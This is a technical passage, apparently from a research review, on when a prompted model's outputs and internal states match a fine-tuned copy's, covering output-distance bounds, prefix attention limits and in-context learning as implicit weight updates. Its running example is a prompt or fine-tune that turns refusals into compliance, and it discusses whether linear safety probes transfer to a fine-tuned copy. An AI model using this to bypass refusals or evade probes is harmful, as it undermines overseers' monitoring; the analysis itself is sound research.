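The state that goes into the output matrix has much less freedom. Most transformers first rescale the last layer's state to a standard size. Let z be the rescaled state of the prompted original and z′ that of the target, and suppose both models have the same output matrix W, with one row per token. Their scores are then Wz and Wz′. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, so the two models give identical probabilities exactly when

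Wz = Wz′ + c**1**

for some number c, where **1** is a vector of ones. Subtracting the average over all tokens from each side removes c and leaves

W_c(z − z′) = 0

where W_c is W with its average row subtracted from every row. If W_c has *full column rank*, the only vector that it maps to zero is zero itself, and so z = z′. Identical next-token probabilities have forced identical states.

Full column rank requires more tokens in the vocabulary than dimensions in the state. Language models easily meet this condition. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Requiring a shared output matrix W is more restrictive. A LoRA fine-tune that changes only the attention and feed-forward matrices meets this requirement, but full fine-tuning will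 usually change W too.

If the output matrices differ, identical probabilities still imply an invertible linear map between the final states. To prove this, Nielsen and colleagues choose one token as a reference and subtract its row of W from the rows of m other tokens, where m is the dimension of the state. These differences form the columns of L in one model and of L′ in the other. Equal probabilities give Lᵀz = L′ᵀz′. If the m tokens are chosen so that L has an inverse, then z = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀz′, which is a linear map. It is invertible if the states for different texts also span the whole space. With a shared output matrix, L and L′ are equal and the map is the identity, as above.

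*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the rank condition fails. The probabilities then determine only the part of the state that affects them. For example, if the states have three dimensions but the differences between the rows of W span only two, the component of the state perpendicular to those two dimensions can take any value without changing any probability.

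Even where it applies, the special case is limited in three ways. It covers only positions where the probabilities agree, so two models that match on the answer's tokens may still have different states at the question's tokens. It concerns only the rescaled state, so the last layer's raw states may still differ in length. It also does not cover earlier layers. For example, suppose one model adds a vector u to its state in layer 20, the other adds it in layer 21, and u does not change the update that layer 21 computes. The models then have different states in layer 20 but identical states from layer 21 onwards. Nielsen and colleagues describe results for intermediate layers as an open problem.

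### Almost equal outputs

The last-layer result requires the probabilities to be exactly equal, and the states can differ greatly even when the probabilities are almost the same. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, an output matrix might map a state (a, b) to the scores (0, −a, −b). This matrix has full column rank after centring, so identical probabilities imply identical states.

Now compare the states (10, 10) and (20, 10), which are 10 apart. Both give the first token a probability above 99.99%. The second token has a probability of about 0.0045% in one case and practically zero in the other, and the third has about 0.0045% in both. The KL divergence from the first distribution to the second is

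0.000045 × 10 − 0.000045 ≈ 0.0004 nats

where the first term comes from the second token and the subtraction from the slightly different totals in softmax. Moving on from (20, 10) to (30, 10) covers the same distance again, but costs only about 0.00000002 nats. KL divergence weights each token's change by its probability, so it hardly registers changes that affect only improbable tokens.

These changes can still matter for behaviour. Suppose the first token begins a compliant answer and the second begins a refusal. A model at (10, 10) and a model at (20, 10) are nearly impossible to tell apart by their answers. If some new text in the request, or a steering vector, then shifts each state by (−10, 0), the first model moves to (0, 10) and refuses about half the time, while the second moves to (10, 10) and still complies more than 99.99% of the time.

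Nielsen and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers models that compute probabilities by applying softmax to the inner products f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the final state for the text x and g(y) is the vector for the output y. In a language model, g(y) is a row of the output matrix. The class includes GPT-style language models, BERT and many image classifiers. When there are more possible outputs than dimensions, the class contains pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose final states are not linear transformations of each other.

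The proof constructs such a pair. In the first model, all the output vectors have the same length ρ, and each input's state is closest in direction to the vector of its correct output. The second model reassigns the vectors among the outputs and moves each group of states along with its output's vector. Each state still points towards the vector of its correct output but now has different neighbours. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all their probability on the correct output, so the divergence between them shrinks towards zero while the states don't change.

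In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased ρ from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. They measured the similarity between the two sets of states by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if some linear map takes one set to the other. This correlation never rose above 0.001.

The theorem proves only that such pairs exist, so it doesn't show that a prompted model and a fine-tuned copy of it would form one. The construction also changes the output vectors, which many fine-tunes don't, but the three-token example shows that the problem remains even when both models share the same output vectors.

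### Distances that do constrain the states

Nielsen and colleagues also look for a measure of output distance that does imply similar states. Their *log-likelihood variance distance* starts from log-probabilities, without weighting them by how probable each output is. For an output y and a fixed reference output y₀, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x), and let ψ′(y) be the same quantity for the other model's probabilities p′. The main term is the largest value, over the outputs, of

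√Var_x[ log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y) ]

together with the same expression with y₀ in place of y inside the probabilities. A second term swaps the roles of inputs and outputs, and two small terms compare the standard deviations themselves. The distance is the largest of the four.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the states is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity is zero when the states, measured through the output vectors, match after rotation and rescaling of each coordinate. The bound is informative only when 2Mε is below 1, so a model with 4,096 dimensions would need a distance below about 0.00012. They acknowledge that the bound is loose, and their own image classifiers were too far apart for it to be informative.

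Those classifiers sorted the photographs of CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and had final states of only two dimensions. In one training run, the states for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between those for automobiles and horses. The two runs had nearly the same loss on test images (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their states was only 0.55. The different arrangements of the categories resemble the construction in the proof. But the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 nats, which is large, so this is evidence that models can perform equally well with different states, but not that they can give nearly equal probabilities with different states.

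Another experiment gives some reason for optimism about large models. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with twenty random starts for each width from 16 to 256 units. The wider networks were closer to one another under the new distance, and their internal states were more similar.

In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure. They centre each model's logits, the scores before softmax, and compute the root-mean-square difference between the two models. In the three-token example, this distance is about 8.2, although the KL divergence is 0.0004. They prove that a small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation if the logits vary enough in every direction.

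KL divergence can bound the logit distance only if every output has a minimum probability τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.01 nats would then guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 234,000, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

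The follow-up also tested the difference by *distillation*, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. This is close to emulation, except that the student's weights change instead of its prompt. One teacher classified synthetic pictures of birds, and a simple linear classifier could also read attributes such as crest colour from its final states. These were the results for that teacher and for students trained on KL divergence or on the absolute differences between logits:

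| Model | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy on attributes, read from the states | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Guessing would score 0.03 on the attributes, so the student trained on KL divergence had lost nearly all of that information, even though it named the birds slightly better than its teacher. However, the student trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so part of its advantage may come from easier training. Nielsen and colleagues had not yet run the experiment on language models.

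These results suggest that a prompt search meant to match the target's states should score candidate prompts by logit differences over the whole vocabulary. The searches that Cai and colleagues proposed, which minimise KL divergence or imitate sampled answers, give little weight to improbable tokens. However, the logits of improbable tokens may be mostly noise, which the search would then fit too.

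### Equal states, different outputs

Matching internal states doesn't guarantee matching outputs either, because a state in one layer affects the output only through the layers after it. Suppose fine-tuning changed only layers 21 to 32 of a 32-layer model. Even with no added prompt, the original and the target would have identical states up to layer 20 on every text, yet one refuses and the other complies. Even a match in the final state doesn't guarantee the same output if fine-tuning changed the output matrix. Swapping the row for a token that begins a refusal with the row for a token that begins a compliant answer would exchange the two tokens' probabilities while leaving every internal state the same. Braun and colleagues prove that in their two-layer networks, one set of hidden states can support different functions.

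Even if the later weights are the same, the prompt can make the two models' states differ after they have matched. Suppose the prompted original and the target have identical states at all the content tokens in layer 20. In layer 21, the original's content tokens can still attend to the prompt, while the target has no prompt, so their states may differ again. Equal states guarantee equal outputs only after the last attention step, and only if everything after it is the same in both models.

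*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. This does not contradict the point above, because the paper treats both kinds of similarity in terms of the information available in the states. Two models' states can contain the same information about whether a request is harmful, even if only one of the models uses it to refuse.

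### Which grade each use requires

Matching outputs can be enough to predict the target's behaviour even when the internal states differ. If the prompted original and the target agree on 1,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic, one can be about 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.3% of such requests. Internal states become important for requests unlike the tested ones. Predictions there depend on the two models responding to new text in the same way, which is the grade of causal mechanism. A match between final states, including the parts that affect only improbable tokens, is weaker evidence, but checking for one would have exposed the difference between (10, 10) and (20, 10).

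Monitoring usually requires the same feature directions at the layer the monitor reads. Suppose a company trains a linear probe on the prompted original that raises an alarm when v·h passes a threshold, then uses it on the fine-tuned copy. The direction v must be the same in both models, and so must the scale, because states twice as long would double every reading while leaving CKA at 1. If the company has labelled examples from the fine-tuned copy, it can retrain the probe, and then an invertible linear map between the models is enough. Matching answers alone are not enough even with retraining, since the classifier that got 0.06 on the bird attributes was fitted to the student's own states.

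An explanation of why the prompted original complies applies to the fine-tuned copy only if both models comply through the same causal mechanism. Someone who studies the original might conclude that the prompt works by suppressing the refusal direction in the middle layers. To test whether this also explains the copy, they would have to restore that direction in both models. If the original goes back to refusing but the copy still complies, the copy complies through a different mechanism, even if its CKA with the original was close to 1.

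## What a prompt can and cannot change in the attention layers

A prompt influences later tokens only through attention, so some of its limits follow from the attention formula. They rule out some matches between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one without any need for a test. Petrov and colleagues derived these limits for a prefix, so they also apply to typed text in the same position.

### One attention head, step by step

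Take one attention head reading a text with no prompt. Write s_ij for the scaled score between content tokens i and j, and α_ij for the share of its attention that token i gives to token j, which is exp(s_ij) divided by the sum of such terms over the content tokens in view. Now put one prefix vector in front, with score s_i0 and value v₀. The weight matrices are frozen, so if the states entering the layer are the same as before, the scores among the content tokens are too. The only change is an extra term, exp(s_i0), in the sum. If g_i is the share of token i's attention that now goes to the prefix, then

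α′_ij = (1 − g_i) α_ij.

A prefix reduces a token's share of attention to every content token by the same factor, so it cannot change the ratios between those shares. Suppose a token gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of its attention to three content tokens. If a prefix takes half of the token's attention, those shares become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The first content token still gets twice as much as the second and six times as much as the third.

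Fine-tuning can reorder the attention weights because it can change the scores they are computed from. For example, lowering the first score by log 6 (about 1.79) and raising the third by the same amount changes the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

If o_i is the head's output (the weighted average of the values) without the prefix, the output with it is

o′_i = (1 − g_i) o_i + g_i v₀.

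The new output is a weighted average of the old output and a vector v₀ that does not depend on the content. The content affects only how far the output moves towards v₀.

Suppose the values of the three content tokens are the single numbers 10, 0 and −10. The original head outputs 5, and the fine-tuned head, with its shares reversed, outputs −5. A prefix that takes half the attention and has a value of −15 makes the original head match the fine-tuned one exactly, since 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−15) = −5. But on a second text with the same scores and the values −10, 0 and 10, the fine-tuned head outputs 5, while the original head with the same prefix outputs −10.

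No other prefix works for both texts, because the first needs a prefix value below −5 and the second needs one above 5, however much attention the prefix takes. Adding more vectors to the prefix doesn't help, because the attending token is the same in both texts and so gets the same average value from the prefix.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. For a single transformer layer that meets mild conditions, it constructs two training examples that end in the same token but require different outputs at that token, and shows that no soft prompt of any length can fit both. The proof uses the same weighted average. Each example restricts the prompt's contribution to a cone of possible directions, and the two examples are chosen so that their cones do not meet.

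They also ran the experiment with ten-dimensional states and three such pairs of examples. Beyond a certain length, lengthening the soft prompt did not reduce the error further. Fine-tuning the feed-forward network brought the error almost to zero, as did a rank-two LoRA on the same network. A feed-forward network can map any two different inputs to any two outputs, so the shared token does not prevent it from fitting the examples.

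### Longer prompts and more heads

With a prefix of n vectors, a weighted average of their n values replaces v₀, with weights set by how much attention token i gives each vector. The shift can then point in up to n independent directions, depending on the attending token. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues inspected, however, tokens divided their attention among the prefix vectors in almost the same way whatever the input. The researchers suggest that each vector's two roles compete, since its key has to attract attention and its value has to set the direction of the shift.

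Real layers have many heads, and the limit applies to each one separately. Suppose one head attends mostly to the first word of a request and another attends mostly to the last. A prefix that takes 99% of the first head's attention and 1% of the second's doesn't change how either head divides its remaining attention among the request's words. But the layer now gets most of its information about the request from the last word. So a prompt may be able to switch between attention patterns that the layer already has, even though it can't give a head a new one.

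The result also assumes that the prompt comes before the content. A prompt placed after the content can attend to it, so the prompt's states in the deeper layers vary with the content. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether such prompts are more powerful. Li and Liang found that trained vectors placed between the input and the answer did worse than a prefix, but this does not answer the question because those vectors could not vary with the input.

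### Sorting, selecting and counting

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers to test the limit. The first had one layer and one head, and learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, and a prefix of one vector reached 0%. The original model attended to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning reversed this order, but with the prefix the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

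A second model, with one layer and four heads, learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in its training inputs indicated which task to do, so it performed each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to 90–98% and lowered accuracy on the other three to 1% or less. The heads already had the attention patterns for all four tasks. Petrov and colleagues think that the layer computes the four solutions in parallel, and that the shift from the prefix determines which one the feed-forward network uses. The layer's outputs form a separate cluster for each prefix, which supports this explanation. Genewein and colleagues describe this kind of selection as Bayesian conditioning.

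Petrov and colleagues used a deeper model and prefixes of ten vectors to test two tasks outside the training set. Accuracy was 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, which combines two skills the model already had. It was 1% on the double histogram, which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 5, 2, 5, 5, 2 becomes 3, 2, 3, 3, 2. This task requires the model to find matching digits and count them, which none of the four training tasks involved.

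The double histogram isn't hard for a transformer, since two layers with two heads each are enough to solve it. The prefix didn't fail for lack of trainable parameters either, because a rank-one LoRA with exactly as many parameters as a prefix of 12 vectors reached 92%, compared with 0% for the prefix.

Petrov and colleagues attribute the failure to the need for new attention patterns, but the one-layer result doesn't fully explain it. Their LoRA trained only the feed-forward networks, so the query and key matrices didn't change. If the model formed new attention patterns, it did so because different states reached its attention layers, and a prefix can change those states too. The LoRA can presumably change them in more useful ways. Training may also have missed a prefix that would have worked. The sorting result is cleaner evidence for the limit because that model had only one attention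 layer.

### How one vector can hold every answer

These failures seem to conflict with the transformer that Petrov and colleagues built by hand, in which a single soft token can select any of the V^V mappings from a one-token question to a one-token answer.

The construction stores the answers in the soft token's vector. In the version that generates a fixed sequence, suppose there are ten tokens and the model should produce tokens 4, 7 and 2. The soft token is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), with one entry for each position. At the second position, one head copies this vector and another adds 1 to the second entry, giving (0.3, 1.6, 0.1). The feed-forward network subtracts 1 from every entry and sets negative results to zero, which leaves (0, 0.6, 0), and then converts 0.6 into token 7. In the version that answers questions, the vector has an entry for each possible question, and the model looks up the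 answer in the same way.

This is consistent with the limit on attention because, for every mapping, one head reads the soft token and the other reads the current place in the table. Changing the mapping changes only the value that the first head copies, and a prefix can set that value freely. Ordinary trained models don't contain machinery for reading answers out of a single vector like this. And, as Petrov and colleagues point out, someone who already had a table of all the answers wouldn't need to train anything.

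### Prompts as universal approximators

*Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) makes a stronger claim. A universal approximator can come as close as required to any function in some broad class. According to a survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a single attention head with the right prefix can approximate any continuous function. For whole sequences, the model's depth has to grow in proportion to their length. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove a similar theorem for soft prompts in the same paper as their two impossible examples. They build a transformer that uses the prompt as an index into a huge list of functions.

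*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) gives a construction that shows why one head can do this even though its output is only a weighted average. The construction uses the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, an old statistical method that predicts a function's value at x by averaging its known values at nearby points. Each known point x_i gets the weight exp(−‖x − x_i‖²/2h²), where h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the weights are then scaled to add up to one.

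Attention can compute the same average. Expanding the square gives

−‖x − x_i‖²/2h² = x·x_i/h² − ‖x_i‖²/2h² − ‖x‖²/2h².

The last term is the same for every i, so softmax cancels it. The rest is an inner product of x with a fixed vector, plus a constant, a form an attention score can take. Hsu and Lai therefore use one soft-prompt vector per known point and solve linear equations to give it the right key and value.

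For example, suppose the function is x² and the known points are 0, 1 and 2, with values 0, 1 and 4. With h = 0.5 and x = 1, the weights before scaling are 0.135, 1 and 0.135, and the prediction is 1.21 instead of 1. More points and a smaller h bring the prediction closer to 1.

Here the prompt receives nearly all the weight in the average above, because Hsu and Lai raise its scores to suppress the content token's attention to itself. The old output o_i then contributes almost nothing, and the content matters only through its query, which determines how attention divides among the prompt vectors. The limit still holds, but it has no effect here because a single content token has no relative attention among content tokens to preserve or change.

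The attention layer in this construction can have random, untrained weights, so the result is weak evidence about what a trained model has learned, as with the untrained network of Genewein and colleagues. The prompt holds all the information about the function and can get very long. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error bound for the smoothest functions the result covers shrinks as n^(−2/(2+D)), where n is the number of prompt vectors and D is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. With D = 10, halving the bound requires 64 times as many vectors. These vectors are solutions of equations, not embeddings of real tokens, so the result doesn't help an attacker who can only enter text.

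Yu and colleagues prove a separate limit on hard prompts. They construct two queries for which any transformer's outputs become more and more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the model can't answer both well. They note that this is compatible with the positive theorems, which use soft prompts or specially built transformers.

### From one layer to many

The formula for a single head applies in every layer, but it compares the prompted model with the unprompted one only in the first. In layer 20, the prompt still reduces the attention on each content token by the same proportion, but the states arriving there already carry the prompt's effects from the 19 earlier layers. The formula therefore compares the head with what it would do if it didn't attend to the prompt but still received those altered states.

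Petrov and colleagues work out the next layer's attention in a simplified case, with nothing between the two attention layers. Write H for the product of the second layer's query and key matrices, so that its original scores are o_iᵀHo_j. If the prefix takes the same share g at every position in the first layer, the new scores are

(1 − g)² o_iᵀHo_j + g(1 − g) v₀ᵀHo_j + (terms that are the same for every j).

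The terms in brackets don't affect the softmax. Of the remaining terms, the first shrinks the original scores, and the second gives each content token a bonus that depends on that token and the prefix. This bonus can reverse the ranking of the tokens. Suppose three tokens have original scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. With g = 0.5, the scores shrink to 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If the bonuses are 0, 1 and 2, the totals are 0.5, 1.25 and 2, and the shares become 13%, 28% and 59%.

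The bonus is the same whichever token is attending, so the prefix can't make some changes. Suppose one token attends more to the first of two words and another attends more to the second. The prefix can shift both towards the same word but can't make them swap. Fine-tuning can, for instance by reversing the sign of H. If the prefix takes different shares of attention at different positions, some swaps become possible, but the additional terms are still products of one factor for each token, which is less flexible than choosing H freely.

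In a real model, a feed-forward network also sits between the two layers. It can turn a constant shift into a change that depends on the content, because the shift may push a unit past its threshold on some inputs but not others. After dozens of layers, nobody has a simple description of what a prompt can do to attention. Petrov and colleagues argue that prompts remain less flexible, since a prefix vector interacts with each content state only through a single score per head, and everything else the signal passes through is frozen. They acknowledge that they studied mostly toy problems and that it is an open question how limited prompts are in large trained models.

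In their 2023 preprint, Petrov and colleagues call prompting methods "strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning" and say that these methods cannot learn tasks that need new attention patterns. In the abstract published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, they changed "strictly" to "potentially" and "cannot learn" to "may not be able to learn". Both versions make the same claim about relative attention within a layer. The later wording is safer because the one-layer proof doesn't extend to deep models.

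### Do prefixes change attention in real models?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute the usual reading of the limit. They say the limit holds for shallow transformers but not for modern deep ones, in which prefixes do change attention patterns. They trained prefixes of 32 vectors and mapped the last layer's relative attention over the content by leaving out the prefix positions and rescaling the remaining shares to add up to one. The maps differed from those of the original model.

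This agrees with the algebra, since the last layer receives states that the prefix has already changed. The formula still holds within that layer. However, the evidence is thin, with heatmaps for only one example from each of two datasets. Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared the internal states of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without the prefix, and found a CKA of 0.82 in layer 18. A 16-vector prefix gave 0.88 and a 64-vector prefix gave 0.80. They treat this comparison as a close approximation of the change in attention, but a prefix can change the states a lot while relative attention stays the same, as happens in a first layer.

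Changing the attention did not make the prefixes effective. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B-Chat on one example per category and measured its accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions (naming the emotion in a comment) | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 |
| DBpedia (sorting encyclopedia entries by topic) | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| BigBench (understanding dates) | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 |

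They attribute this to a trade-off in the weighted average. If g_i is large, the prefix outweighs the content, and if it is small, the prefix has little effect. To avoid this, they take the prefix out of the softmax and add a trained term that doesn't take attention weight away from the content. The new method scored 45.2, 92.7 and 71.2 on the same tasks. This is consistent with their explanation, but the added term is also more flexible than a prefix, so either difference could account for the gain.

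The trade-off also affects typed prompts. If all tokens had equal scores, a 50-token prompt would receive half of the last token's attention when followed by a 50-token request, but only 5% when followed by a 950-token text. A 10,000-token prompt before the same 50-token request would receive 99.5%. Yu and colleagues prove that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average error per token. They also prove that when the prompt is much longer than the query and answer, the model assigns an answer nearly the same probability for any two queries with the same length and last token.

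What counts as "much longer" depends on the transformer, and a trained model can give a few important tokens very high scores. An operator therefore can't use the theorems to predict the length at which a system prompt stops working. But the theorems are a reason to check whether a prompted model still matches the fine-tuned model late in long answers, because the fine-tuned weights, unlike the prompt's influence, aren't diluted as the text grows.

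### Which results measure the same thing

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once the quantities are separated:

| Result | What it is about | Weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, attention limit | Relative attention over the content, for given inputs to a layer | Any | Prefix |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Relative attention over the content in the last layer, after the inputs have changed | Trained | Prefix |
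| Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, two examples | One layer's output at a shared token | Any that meet mild conditions | Soft prompt |
| Petrov and colleagues, capacity | Number of mappings that a prompt can select | Built by hand | One soft token |
| Hsu and Lai | The function computed from a single content token | Random | Soft prompt |
| Yu and colleagues | Probability of the correct answers | Any | Hard prompt |

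Only the first two concern the same quantity, and they measure it under different conditions. The two impossible examples follow from the same formula as the attention limit but concern the layer's output. The capacity and approximation results concern which functions a model can compute, and it can compute many of them without changing how its content tokens attend to one another.

The conclusion about representational equivalence is firmest for the first layer. If fine-tuning changed the query and key matrices there, a prompt generally cannot reproduce the target's first-layer states on all texts, for the same reason that no prefix could fit both texts in the example with the reversed shares. This obstacle doesn't arise if fine-tuning left the early layers unchanged. The outputs may still match in either case.

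Petrov and colleagues also argue that since prompts can't create new skills, successful adversarial prompts show that safety training hides undesirable skills instead of removing them. This fits the running example, but their experiments don't establish it for large models. A model trained on a vast amount of text has many attention patterns that a prompt can select and combine, so it is hard to tell which behaviours would need a new pattern.

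## Whether a context works as a temporary weight update

A language model often learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, although its weights stay the same. This *in-context learning* looks a lot like fine-tuning on the same examples. If the resemblance were exact, pasting the compliant copy's training examples into the original's prompt would make the original behave, for that conversation, as if it had been trained on them.

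In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose that in-context learning in real language models is implicit fine-tuning. In their account, GPT computes something like gradients from the examples and applies them to itself through attention. They also report that prompted and fine-tuned models behaved similarly in several respects on real tasks.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

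The theory starts from a similarity between two formulas. Take a linear model that predicts y as Wx. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over N examples changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − Wx_i) x_iᵀ

where η sets the size of the step. For a new input x, the prediction therefore changes by

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ_i (y_i − Wx_i)(x_i·x).

A gradient step on a linear layer changes its output for a new input by a sum over the training examples. Each term is an example's error multiplied by the inner product of that example's input with the new one. Attention has the same form, except that it applies softmax to the inner products of the keys and query. Without softmax, an attention layer with the training inputs as keys, the errors as values and the new input as the query computes exactly this change.

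*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) constructs weights for such a layer. Suppose the prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks about x = 3, with W starting at 0 and η at 0.2. Gradient descent changes W by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the updated W predicts 1 × 3 = 3. The attention layer weights the values 2 and 4 by 1 × 3 and 2 × 3, which gives 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3. The right answer is 6, and more layers can take more gradient descent steps towards it.

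They also trained a layer of this kind on random regression problems, without building gradient descent into it. The trained layer performed the same as one gradient step, and its weights matched the construction after rescaling. So training can produce a layer that does gradient descent, at least in this setting.

The setting is quite different from that of a chat model. The layer has no softmax, each token holds both an input and its answer, and the model trains only on regression problems. Von Oswald and colleagues relax the second assumption by showing that trained transformers can first pair inputs and answers that arrive as separate tokens. They expect their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning without training* that the formal analysis by Dai and colleagues also assumes linear attention.

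Dropping softmax matters a lot for emulation. Without it, the context's contribution to the output is

Σ_i v_i (k_i·q) = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q

and the matrix in brackets is the same for every query q. A context then really does act as one fixed matrix. With softmax, the weights also depend on a total that changes with the query, so the sum no longer splits this way. Even a layer with linear attention normally has nowhere to store the matrix. Dherin and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and others that exact conversion into the weights is impossible in standard designs, which is why Chen and others added extra terms to the attention layers.

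### Tests on pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of weights makes a transformer do gradient descent on its context from the claim that models trained on ordinary text do so. The constructions prove the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from it.

They give several reasons for doubt. The constructed layer has the factor η/N built into its weights, but N, the number of examples, varies from prompt to prompt. At the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, whereas the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. (This argument is weaker than it looks, because rotating the coordinates that represent the tokens would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.) During GPT-J's training, its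 ability to learn a news-classification task in context stayed about the same while its weights kept changing, which a single set of constructed weights can't explain.

Example order provides a cleaner test, because batch gradient descent sums over all the examples and so gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with the same eight news examples in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied far more than they did after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two common variants that can be sensitive to order. This rules out exact equivalence between prompting and batch gradient descent, but not a looser resemblance.

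Shen and colleagues then compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples from four classification datasets. Some fine-tuning runs trained the whole model, and others trained only the value matrix of one layer, where the theory suggests the implicit learning might happen. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompted runs that differed only in the order of the examples. Prompting was also usually more accurate. On the news dataset, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

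The token comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths also had little in common with one another by the same measure. Also, 200 passes over eight examples will probably overfit, whereas the theory describes a few gradient steps. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

Dherin and colleagues also cite a finding by Min and others that fits poorly with the gradient-descent account. Replacing the answers in the prompt's examples with random ones reduced performance surprisingly little, whereas a model fine-tuned on random answers would be learning noise. Wei and others later found that larger models do start to follow switched answers, so the resemblance to training may depend on the model's size.

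### An exact identity for one token

None of these tests rules out a prompt being equivalent to some weight update other than the one that training on its examples would produce. Dherin and colleagues prove that an equivalent update always exists for a single token, except in a degenerate case.

Let a be the output of the attention step for some token without the context, and a + d the output with it. The feed-forward network then multiplies this vector by its first weight matrix, W. To get the same result without the context, we need a matrix U such that (W + U)a = W(a + d), which simplifies to Ua = Wd. One solution is

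U = W d aᵀ / |a|²

because aᵀa = |a|², so multiplying U by a leaves Wd. The formula works whenever a isn't zero. U is a column vector times a row vector, so its rank is at most one, like the smallest possible LoRA correction. Dherin and colleagues show that no other matrix does the job with a smaller sum of squared entries.

A transformer layer also adds the attention output directly to the feed-forward result, so a second change is needed, which is to add d to the final bias. With both changes in every layer, the patched model without the context has the same state at that token, at each layer, as the original model with the context. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression problems, and the states agreed to about one part in a million.

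This is the strictest grade of representational equivalence, but only at one token. Suppose W is the identity matrix and the context shifts a = (1, 0) by d = (0, 1). The formula gives

U = [0 0; 1 0]

with the semicolon separating the rows. W + U then maps (1, 0) to (1, 1), as it should. Now take another token with a = (0, 1) and the same shift. With the context, the result is (0, 2). But U maps (0, 1) to zero, so the patched layer returns (0, 1), as if there were no context at all. The update can also do too much. For a = (2, 0), it adds (0, 2) instead of (0, 1).

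In this example, a fixed bias of (0, 1) would work for every token because the shift is always the same. In real attention, the shift depends on how much each token attends to the prefix. If every token gave the same share g of its attention to a prefix vector with value v₀, scaling W by 1 − g and adding gWv₀ to the first layer's bias would be a single exact update for that step. Because the share varies by token, so does the exact update, whereas fine-tuning applies one update to all tokens.

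The identity holds for random weights, for gibberish prompts, and for recurrent networks, which process text without attention. It therefore isn't evidence that the model has learned anything from its context. Dherin and colleagues show that the updates can take the form of gradient descent as the context grows, but note that any sequence of additive updates can be written as gradient descent with a suitable loss.

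Their comparison with actual training is more informative. They gave a small pretrained transformer the same regression examples either in its context or as fine-tuning data for its feed-forward weights. Both methods reduced error on new inputs in much the same way, and the two sets of weight updates pointed in similar directions. This supports the gradient-descent account for regression, but not for a chat model.

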